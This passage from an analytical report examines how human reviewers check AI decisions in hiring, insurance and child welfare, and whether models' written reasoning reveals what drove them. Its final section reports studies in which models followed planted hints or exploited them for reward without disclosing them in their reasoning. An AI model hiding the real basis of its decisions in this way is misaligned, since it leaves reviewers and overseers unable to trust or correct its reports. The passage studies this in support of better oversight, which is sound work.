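In Stewart's example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42, below the required 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and changing her name instead raises it to 0.58. The employer must then justify these differences, but it does not automatically have to reverse the decision.

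The limit on queries protects the model from people who would copy it or learn to game it, but it also restricts what an applicant can discover. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same file. Testing every combination of six such attributes would take 63 queries, more than Stewart is allowed.

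A single comparison can also mislead. Roy and colleagues made 80 versions of each of their résumés with different Indian names. They found no statistically significant link between a surname's caste category and the scores or shortlisting decisions, but individual swaps sometimes made a large difference. On one IT résumé, a model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. Another model scored a legal résumé 23 points higher with the surname from the disadvantaged group. Maria's 16-point gain from a new name could reflect the same instability. A careful reviewer would first rerun the unchanged file several times to see how much the score varies by itself, then do the same with the altered file and with several other names.

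Some influences on a decision are not in the applicant's file, such as the order in which the model sees the résumés. When Roy and colleagues showed four models two résumés and asked for the better candidate, all four picked the stronger one significantly more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés, the strongest candidate did best when listed last. If the logistics company's model compares applicants with each other, the reviewer should rerun the comparison in a different order. A rejection that depends on the order has no basis in the employer's standard. As with the ten retrained models, this discredits the decision but doesn't show that the applicant deserved to pass.

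The form of the output affects how much a probe can reveal. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from the résumé for a software engineering job, the average score one model gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted every version. A reviewer who saw only the shortlisting decisions would have concluded that the qualifications made no difference.

Stewart also offers evidence that such access matters more than explanations. In a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, challengers who had obtained evidence about the system won 101 of their 109 resolved cases, while those without it won 1 of 11. Among challengers with evidence, the success rate was about the same whether the organisation had explained its decision well, badly or not at all. However, lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, and challengers with strong cases may be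 more likely to obtain evidence. Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and claims no causal link. A single researcher coded the cases, and the number of failed challenges differs between the paper's tables. The survey is consistent with the argument for probing, but it can't show how many rejected applicants would win if they could test the model.

### A right outcome on an unlawful basis

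The strongest argument for giving reviewers the model's reasoning is that a decision can have the right outcome but an unlawful basis. Suppose a model rejects a woman who lacks a licence the job requires, but would have passed a man with the same file. The reviewer finds no wrong or missing facts and confirms the rejection, even though the employer may have had no right to reject the applicant because of her sex.

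The framework of Freiesleben and colleagues does not cover this applicant's complaint, because they deliberately leave aside ethical objections, including objections to the use of protected attributes that help to predict the outcome. Huang and Grote think she has grounds to contest the decision. In their view, it is enough that she would have been accepted if she had belonged to a different group and everything else had stayed the same. They do not require that sex be the main reason for the rejection, or that the model treat women worse on average.

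Reviewers rarely find such a problem in a single file, but they can find it by comparing many. Stewart cites the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's case against iTutorGroup, which the company settled in 2023 for $365,000. The agency could show that the hiring software systematically filtered out applicants over 55 only because it could examine results across applicants. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, had no such data when he challenged the use of a risk score in his sentencing. He could neither verify the score nor compare his treatment with that of similar defendants, and he lost.

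Paired tests are more precise than comparing past results, because the two files in a pair differ in only one respect. Suppose the company takes 1,000 applications, makes a copy of each that differs only in the applicant's apparent sex, and runs both versions through the model. The decision is the same in 960 pairs, but in the other 40 the model passes only the man 31 times and only the woman 9 times. If sex made no systematic difference, the 40 should split roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests. The company would have strong evidence of discrimination without reading the model's reasoning. The reasoning might not have helped, since Karvonen and Marks found that it can leave out such influences.

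An even split would be harder to interpret. It would suggest that the model is unstable rather than biased against women, but 20 women would still have lost an interview that a man with the same file would have got. Huang and Grote ask that dependence on a forbidden attribute be robust before it triggers review, so the company should rerun those 20 pairs to see whether the difference persists.

Paired tests work less well for indirect discrimination. A model can use postcode as a stand-in for race, and changing the name on the application would not reveal it. Testers can vary the postcode too, but only if they suspect it, and someone must then decide whether it is a legitimate consideration. Stewart also warns that a company could make its system behave well on recognisable test cases, much as carmakers cheated on emissions tests, and suggests unannounced audits with unfamiliar cases. Paired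 tests therefore largely answer the objection when testers can isolate and change the forbidden attribute, but only partly when the model relies on proxies. Either way, testers need to run the model on many files, which a reviewer with one file and a queue of other cases usually can't do.

### How much evidence it takes to overrule

A reviewer almost never has proof. She has to act on a probability, and the right point at which to overrule depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *q* be the probability that the rejection is wrong, given everything the reviewer knows. Suppose a wrong rejection costs three times as much as a wrong acceptance, which here means a needless interview. If she upholds the rejection, the expected cost is 3*q*. If she overrules it, the expected cost is 1 − *q*. Overruling is therefore better when

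3*q* > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 0.25.

She should overrule the rejection if there is more than a one in four chance that it is wrong, even if it is probably right.

Before she opens the file, her best estimate of *q* is the share of rejections that are wrong. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of finding it if the rejection is wrong, divided by the probability of finding it if the rejection is right. If 10% of rejections are wrong, the odds that a given rejection is wrong start at 1 to 9. To raise those odds to 1 to 3, which is a 25% chance, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 3. If only 1% of rejections are wrong, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the ratio must be 33.

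Suppose 30% of wrongly rejected applicants could produce something like the stockroom letter, but only 5% of rightly rejected ones could. The letter then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If 10% of the model's rejections are wrong, the letter raises the chance of error in this case to 40%, and the reviewer should overrule the rejection. If only 1% are wrong, the letter raises the chance to about 6%, and she should uphold the rejection, even though the letter is just as genuine.

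The table shows the likelihood ratio needed under other assumptions about error rates and costs.

| Share of rejections that are wrong | Both mistakes cost the same | Wrong rejection costs 3 times as much | Wrong rejection costs 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 19 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 99 | 33 | 9.9 |

A required ratio below 1, as in the top right corner, means the reviewer should overrule unless she finds a reason not to in the file. In that case, the employer would do better to lower the model's pass mark.

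The same arithmetic applies to a reviewer's whole record. Section 1's lenient reviewer rescued 100 applicants and caused about 56 needless interviews. The employer counts each rescue as worth three needless interviews, so her reversals were well worth making. Now suppose the company improves its model until only 20 of the 2,000 rejections are wrong, instead of 200. If the reviewer still catches half the wrong ones and reverses about 3% of the right ones, she rescues 10 applicants, worth 30 interviews to the employer, but causes about 62 needless ones. Her reversals now do the employer more harm than good, even though she is no worse at reviewing.

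A reviewer should start from the error rate for cases like the one under appeal. If the scores are informative, a rejection one point below the pass mark is more likely to be wrong than one forty points below it, so even a score without reasoning helps. Appealed rejections are probably wrong more often than rejections in general, because people with a fact to add have more reason to appeal. A company rarely knows these rates exactly, but it can estimate them by having experts decide a random sample of rejections from scratch.

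### Evidence the model has already used

Reviewers can easily overestimate how strongly a CV suggests that a rejection was wrong. Suppose six years in planning is four times as common among suitable applicants as among unsuitable ones. The likelihood ratio the reviewer needs is how much more common that experience is among wrong rejections than among right ones, and the model had the experience as an input in both cases. If it weighted the experience properly, the experienced applicants it rejected mostly had some other weakness. Six years in planning may then be hardly more common among the wrong rejections, which would make the ratio close to 1 rather than 4.

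*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, analyses the general problem of combining a person's judgment with an AI's when their evidence may overlap. Each has some evidence about a yes-or-no question, and λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. When the two are equally capable, the best rule is to multiply the logarithm of each one's likelihood ratio by 1/(1 + λ) and add the results. Each therefore counts in full when there is no overlap and half when the overlap is complete. If both read the same CV and each arrives at a likelihood ratio of 4, the combined ratio is 4, whereas treating the opinions as independent would give 16.

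This mistake, called correlation neglect, leads reviewers to treat the model's agreement as confirmation. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, gives the example of a radiologist who takes a wrong diagnosis as verified because the AI agrees. Similarly, a reviewer who finds the warehouse applicant's software experience thin, then sees that the model rejected her, may feel sure of a judgment that rests on one line of the CV. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* states that additional information never harms a perfectly rational decision-maker but can harm one who ignores its overlap with what they already know.

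In the MIT model, a more capable AI can make such a person less accurate, because it gives her more evidence to count twice. With 90% overlap and full trust in the AI, she does worse than she would alone unless the AI's evidence is at least 80% as informative as her own. But the loss can be small. Under the formula, the accuracy of someone who is right 76% of the time alone falls to about 75% at worst.

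The study's data show a different problem, which is that people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Kong and colleagues used an existing experiment in which online workers answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Help raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers helped by GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but the model alone scored 88.4%. The estimated overlap was low, about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out that workers ignored it completely. These were quiz questions and older models, and Kong and colleagues warn against applying the estimates to medicine or hiring. A reviewer who reads the same CV as the model probably has much more overlap than 13%.

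How much the reviewer's information overlaps with the model's depends on what the model used, which may be less than it received. Roy and colleagues asked four models to check résumés for particular qualifications. All four reliably noticed additional qualifications, but when three required ones were missing, detection ranged from 26% to 87%. A fact in the file that the model overlooked is nearly as good a ground for overruling it as a new fact. A faithful reasoning trace could point the reviewer to such a fact, but she can also test for one without the trace. If she deletes the line about planning experience and the score stays the same, the model probably gave that experience no weight, and she has a reason to weigh it herself.

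### When human correction makes a good model worse

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced job tests for low-skilled service work but let managers overrule the results. Managers who appeared to go against the test more often made worse hires on average, even though managers knew things about applicants that the test did not measure. Roy and colleagues cite the study for its link between exceptions and shorter employee tenure. The result suggests that many exceptions reflected bias or error, but it does not show that every exception was a mistake. The managers also did not have to identify a wrong or missing fact before departing from the test.

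A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), combining them helped when people outperformed the AI and hurt when the AI outperformed people. The experiments predate today's models, so they are better evidence for this pattern than for whether people or AI are stronger now.

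In an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors applied the pattern to medicine, arguing that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, having physicians correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They attribute this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and partly to the loss of skill that comes with relying on AI. Their evidence includes a comparison on difficult real cases, in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 cases, while 20 internists did so 15.9% of the time on a subset of 302.

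The authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated examinations, and that some recent studies still found physicians equal or superior. Two of them also have a financial interest in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

Their argument is strong where the physician and the model have the same information. If the model is right far more often, a physician's disagreement after reading the same notes is little reason to think the model wrong, and will usually fall short of the required likelihood ratio of 33 or more. The argument is much weaker where the physician has information the model lacks. Suppose she discovers that the blood test in the file belongs to another patient. Such a mix-up could easily cause a wrong decision and would be very rare among right ones, so its likelihood ratio could meet even a high requirement.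 She should correct the file and have the case decided again, however good the model is.

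## How often reviewers overrule wrong decisions

The evidence suggests that reviewers who get a model's recommendation without reasons miss a large share of its errors, roughly half in the studies that allow a count. They do better when they have information that didn't come from the model. Some of this evidence comes from organisations that use models, which know what their reviewers did but seldom know which of the model's decisions were wrong. The rest comes from experiments in which researchers planted the errors, but participants usually decided about invented people with nothing at stake.

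### Cigna's claim denials

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to compare the diagnosis code on a claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for that diagnosis. If they don't match, the system flags the claim and one of the company's doctors signs the denial. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) investigated the system for the news organisation ProPublica in *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them*. Former employees told them that the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. Rucker and colleagues also reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month.

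At that average, the 300,000 denials took doctors 100 hours in total, and the one doctor's 60,000 took 20 hours. If she had spent five minutes on each file, her denials that month would have taken 5,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 30 people. Reading the files would have required many more doctors, however diligent the existing ones were.

Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the system exists to speed up payment for routine screenings. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025), the company also says that PxDx is not AI and covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors approved a denial after reviewing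 the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Cigna does not mention the patient's records, and without them a doctor could easily miss a clerk's mistake in the diagnosis code.

Patients sued in July 2023, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of their case proceed in March 2025. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) repeats the 300,000 denials and the 1.2 seconds as allegations. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. No court has found that the doctors failed to review the claims.

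The judge resolved one factual dispute in Cigna's favour. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter whenever it denies a claim through PxDx, and that no such letter existed for three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs had no contrary evidence, so those three could not sue over the use of the algorithm. The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, but claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition survived for some of the other plaintiffs. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes the survival of those claims to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

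The reported figures measure speed, not how often doctors approved a claim that PxDx had flagged or how often they should have. In August 2026, the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) asked the court for a short extension, under which they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can go ahead as a class action. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a similar class action was under way in Connecticut.

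### Reading override and reversal rates

Suppose an insurer's records showed that its doctors overruled 0.5% of automated denials. That looks like rubber-stamping, but reviewers can only catch as many errors as the system makes. If *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, then

override rate = *e* × catch rate + (1 − *e*) × false override rate.

If 0.5% of the denials are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides exactly 0.5% of all denials. If 10% are wrong, doctors with the same override rate catch at most 5% of the errors, and fewer if any of their overrides are mistaken. The catch rate cannot exceed the override rate divided by *e*, the share of denials that are wrong, which gives the following limits.

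| Share of decisions that are wrong | Highest possible catch rate if reviewers overrule 0.5% | Highest possible catch rate if reviewers overrule 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 100% |
| 5% | 10% | 60% |
| 10% | 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 15% |

A low override rate therefore can't show that reviewers are missing wrong decisions without an independent estimate of how often the model is wrong. Review times can be stronger evidence because they limit how much a reviewer could have read, regardless of the model's accuracy.

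The reversal rate on appeal doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because it leaves out the denials that no one appealed. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* reported that about 80% of the Cigna denials that customers appealed were overturned. Suppose an insurer with the same reversal rate denies 1,000 claims, 50 patients appeal and 40 of them win. The share of its denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 4%, if it was right about everyone who did not appeal, to 99%, if it was wrong about all of them. Not appealing is poor evidence that a denial was right, since former Cigna employees told Rucker and colleagues that the company knew many patients would pay rather than go through an appeal. One plaintiff says he learned about PxDx from the ProPublica article, years after his denial, although the denial letter had indicated its use.

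A reversal doesn't prove that the first reviewer misjudged the information available. Cigna says its doctors will overturn a denial if the appeal supplies information that establishes medical necessity. If so, a high reversal rate could mean that the original claims lacked essential documents, or that the documents were there and nobody read them. An insurer can find out which by checking a sample of successful appeals to see whether the decisive document was in the file at the first review.

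### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced a rare record of real reviewers facing known errors. In August 2016, workers on the county's child-welfare hotline began to see a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether a call needed investigation. The score was based on hundreds of pieces of administrative data about the family. If the model rated a child at 18 or above for the risk of removal from home, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the call.

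For a time, however, faulty database queries, discovered only later, returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 calls to recalculate the scores and compare them with the workers' decisions.

The workers sometimes overrode the score, and did so more often when it was wrong. They closed 34% of all calls marked as mandatory and 43% of those marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting, the investigators opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the other families in that range,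 which suggests that the workers' choices were not just luck.

This is the best evidence that reviewers can catch a model's errors without seeing its reasoning, but they caught only 43% of wrongly mandatory calls. The difference between 43% and 34% is also modest. Section 1's formula puts the workers' sensitivity somewhere above 0.2, compared with 1.9 for the careful reviewer there. The comparison is a little unfair to the workers, because they could have had good reason to close a call with a correct score, such as a recent investigation of the family. In this study, "wrong" means that the displayed score differed from what the model would have calculated with the right inputs. A correctly calculated score can still overstate or understate a child's risk, and the glitch provides no evidence of how well the workers noticed errors of that kind.

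### Errors that are visible in a single case

In experiments, reviewers often miss errors that they could detect from the material in front of them. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors) listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. An AI system gave a one-word classification of every recording. The participants read that it had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that and 0% on the last ten. During the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

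The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they overruled 58% of them and accepted the rest. Only six people (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound themselves before seeing the recommendation. This cognitive forcing did not help. In the last block, this group was 52% accurate, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, the gap is too uncertain to show that forcing did harm. The forced group's first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment, so these participants could still hear the difference between a healthy heart and an unhealthy one. They changed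 right answers to wrong ones after seeing the recommendation.

The physicians had been given a reason to defer to the model. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the model is right 96% of the time, it will be right in six out of seven disagreements, and she should usually defer to it. If its accuracy drops to 60%, she will be right in almost three out of four disagreements and should usually keep her own answer. If she doesn't notice the drop, she will keep deferring as she did when the model was more accurate.

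A reviewer could notice a decline in the model's accuracy by counting how often she disagrees with it. She would disagree in about two of every ten cases with a model that is 96% accurate, more than four with one that is 60% accurate, and eight with one that is always wrong. The forced group in the experiment entered their own answers and so saw every disagreement, but only a third of them reported a decline when asked directly. Relying on a reviewer's memory to detect a decline seems unwise, particularly as real malfunctions are likely to be subtler than a system that gets everything wrong. The experiment also differed from clinical work in that participants had no patient to examine and the model's reliability always fell in the same order.

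Reviewers can fail to correct a wrong decision even when finding the right answer takes only simple arithmetic. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work already marked 5 out of 10. A checklist stated which of the student's five answers were right, so the teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grader, and then the teachers entered their own marks.

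When the mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought an AI had given it. After adjustment for the teachers' subject and county, the difference is 0.3 points, or 22% of the colleague group's distance from the fair mark. When the 5 was too lenient, the average distances were 1.9 points for the colleague group and 1.8 for the AI group, and the difference was not significant.

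The AI label therefore made teachers less willing to raise an unfairly low mark, which is worrying for anyone who reviews rejections. But even when teachers had a checklist and the mark was labelled as a human colleague's, they left nearly half of the harsh error uncorrected. Whatever the label, they corrected lenient marks less than harsh ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a similar pattern among judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that were wrong because of human mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, and to go along with ones that were too low for violent offences. People may start out more willing to correct harsh errors than lenient ones, but lose some of that willingness when they believe a machine was responsible.

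Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect of the label mainly to teachers seeing the AI grader as competent and responsible. That explanation is doubtful, because the teachers gave these ratings after they had graded, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague. The label had a clear effect on teachers who reported high technological literacy and no significant effect on those who reported less. These subgroup results are tentative, but they give employers no reason to expect that technically confident staff will be better reviewers.

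### Errors that are visible only across cases

Some errors show up only after many decisions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

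The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of those given the unfavourable label. The drug raised every patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the average physician lost between six and seven recoveries by withholding it from the second group and one or two by withholding it from the first. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their average rating was 51 for the unfavourably labelled patients and 70 for the others, so the favourable label had inflated their opinion of the drug.

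In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the patients with the favourable label and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, although the correct rating was zero.

Following the labels made the evidence harder to interpret. A physician who treats 78% of the 30 favourably labelled patients sees about 16 of them take the drug and recover, so the drug seems to work. She can discover that it is useless only by comparing the treated patients with the six or seven she left untreated. The problem is worse in hiring, because reviewers see no outcomes at all for the applicants they reject.

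Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have been reasonable to trust the labels. The disease was invented, so the physicians had no knowledge of their own to check the AI against, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told them whether the system had been validated. This is a good defence of their first few decisions, but a weaker one of their final ratings, because by then they had seen 60 outcomes. For someone reviewing a real model, the lesson is that watching outcomes is a poor substitute for deliberately comparing them.

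Bias is harder still to detect one case at a time. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened applicants for 16 occupations. For each job, they had four minutes to read a description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. In most rounds, participants also saw which candidates an AI recommended. The researchers simulated these recommendations and controlled their bias.

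Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Their choices also closely followed the AI's when its bias was moderate, and when it ran against common stereotypes. The researchers based the moderate setting on preferences they had measured in real language models. For high-status jobs, the AI in this setting recommended the white candidate over the Black one about 84% of the time.

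Each candidate recommended to these participants was suitable, so no single recommendation gave them grounds to object, and it would be misleading to say that they missed wrong ones. The bias was in the pattern of recommendations, and each participant saw only two biased rounds. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said that they don't reject applicants without human review. If the tools are biased in this way, that review will mostly pass the bias on, however conscientious the reviewers are. An employer would have to look for the bias across many decisions, as in the paired tests of Section 3.

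Wilson and colleagues found that people who thought the AI's recommendations were poor could still be swayed by them under certain circumstances. Participants who first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations, were up to 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) point out in *Resume-ing Control* that the participants were not human resources professionals. Professionals might do better, although Wilson and colleagues found no sign that previous hiring experience made a difference.

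### Overruling too much

Reviewers also reject recommendations that are right. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, participants would have been 90% accurate if they had always followed the AI, but they were only 81% accurate. They must have rejected between about one in ten of its correct classifications, if they caught none of its mistakes, and about one in five, if they caught them all. These participants trusted the AI too little when it worked, although they later trusted it too much when it was broken. Similarly, managers at the firms in Section 3 overruled job tests and hired worse workers.

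Unnecessary overrides can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research by Alex Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges see a risk score for each defendant. Judges overrode scores of low and moderate risk more often for black defendants than for white ones, which helped widen the racial gap in detention. Frequent overrides like these show that judges are exercising independent judgment, but they need to be checked by group before anyone takes them as a sign of good oversight.

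Whether reviewers follow a model too readily or overrule it too often may depend on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as monitoring a cockpit or reading a scan, where there is a fact to discover. Researchers have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where even the best model is often wrong and users lose faith in it after seeing it fail. Screening applicants is partly a forecast, but recruiters rarely find out that a model wrongly rejected someone, so they may not lose faith in it. That may be why Wilson and colleagues' participants followed the AI so readily, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

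### Why some reviewers catch more errors

Unlike most of the experimental participants, the Allegheny workers had their own information about the case. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which were still correct where the model had received a zero. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study had only a label and a recovery rate. Cigna's doctors, if the former employees are right, had even less information.

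Reviewers can easily lose independent information without noticing. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 American recruiters about their use of generative AI between September and December 2025. The recruiters believed they had the final say on candidates, but AI was helping to write the job requirements and interview rubrics, and to summarise what candidates had said in interviews. If a recruiter checks a model's rejection against another model's summary, the two may agree only because both left out the same thing. In the warehouse case, this is a reason to give the reviewer the original CV and cover letter rather than a summary.

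Independent information helps only if reviewers have time to read it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on automated advice, and they list having time to inspect the records among the likely reasons for the Allegheny result. The logistics company could make time for this, since reviewing its 2,000 rejections at five minutes each would take about 170 hours, or roughly a month of one person's work. But more time would not have helped every reviewer described above. Schlicker and colleagues' participants could replay each heart sound as often as they liked, and still accepted 42% of the wrong recommendations in the last block.

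Their problem seems to have been a lack of confidence in their own judgment. In the group that answered first, people became less sure of their initial classifications as the AI got worse, though these were no less accurate, and their trust in the AI fell more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves rather than the system. The Allegheny workers were in a stronger position because they had learned to assess calls before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that later recruits, who have never worked without it, would do as well. Surati and colleagues report a related worry that relying on AI erodes recruiters' skills, most severely among junior staff. A company's first reviewers may therefore be its best, so good results in the first year don't guarantee good results in the fifth.

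The last difference is how difficult or risky it is to disagree. In the experiments it was neither, yet people still deferred. In Allegheny, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a call marked as mandatory, but they still closed a third of them, so a moderate obstacle does not stop people who have good grounds. The consequences of being wrong may have mattered more. Below the highest scores, workers could freely correct errors in either direction, but they mainly corrected scores that were too low. A needless investigation burdens a family, but a worker who ignores a call about a child in danger may be held responsible for much worse. A reviewer of job applications has the opposite incentive. If she overrules the rejection of a hopeless applicant, the hiring manager will complain about the wasted interview, but her employer will probably never find out if she upholds a wrong rejection.

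## Whether a model's written reasoning shows what drove its decision

Most of the reviewers in the previous section judged recommendations that came without reasons. An employer could also give them the model's reasoning, which would help a great deal if it showed what drove the decision. In tests, however, the reasoning often omits a factor that drove the decision. Reviewers also usually see less than the model wrote.

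### How a model produces its reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating each from all the text so far, including the file it received and anything it has already written. A reasoning model that screens the warehouse application writes a trace before its decision, so it calculates "reject" partly from the trace. If the trace contains the words "fourteen months unexplained", those words can make a rejection more likely.

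But that text also includes the application, so the applicant's name or the tone of her letter can affect the decision without passing through the trace. Either can also affect the trace. For example, the model might call a gap worrying in one application and minor in another because of the applicant's name, without mentioning the name.

How much a reasoning trace affects the model's answer seems to depend on the task. Researchers test this by cutting traces short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment of this kind on Claude models, in which the trace's influence varied substantially between tasks.

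Training does little to encourage models to write a complete account of what influenced their decisions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. If the score depends only on the final answer, listing everything that influenced that answer does not raise the score. Young reports a finding by Anthropic that fits this explanation. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints in less than 2% of cases.

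A rationale that a model writes after the word "reject" can't have influenced the decision. The model is continuing a text that already contains the rejection, so the rationale only needs to fit the file and the outcome, and several reasons besides the true one would fit. An employer can ask for the reasons before the decision, which at least allows them to affect it. But a reasoning model writes its reasoning trace before both, and may already have settled on a decision there.

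### What reaches the reviewer

The invented texts for the warehouse application in Section 1 show how a summary can leave out the reason for a decision. In the raw trace, the deciding point was that the applicant was not clearly in the top tenth, but in the summary it was her software experience. A reviewer with only the summary would focus on that experience and would not know to ask whether the employer had ever set a top-tenth rule.

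Young measured a similar loss between the trace and the final answer in 12 open-weight models. The models answered exam questions that included a planted hint, and Young searched both texts for words that referred to it. On average, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. DeepSeek R1 had a relatively small gap, with 95.5% and 72.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but final answers may simply be too short to mention everything. Under either explanation, someone who reads only the final answers misses most mentions of the hint.

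A reviewer who sees only a summary of the trace misses both what the trace omits and what the summary leaves out. If a trace discloses a factor in 70% of cases and the summary keeps half of those disclosures, the reviewer learns of the factor in 35% of cases. An employer that rents a model with a hidden trace can't find out how much the summary omits, because it can't compare the summary with the trace.

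### The hint test

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the main test of faithfulness in 2023. They added misleading hints to questions, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, and found that models followed the hints but never mentioned them in their explanations. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the idea to models that write long reasoning traces. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

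Young repeated the test on the 12 open-weight models, with 498 multiple-choice questions. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
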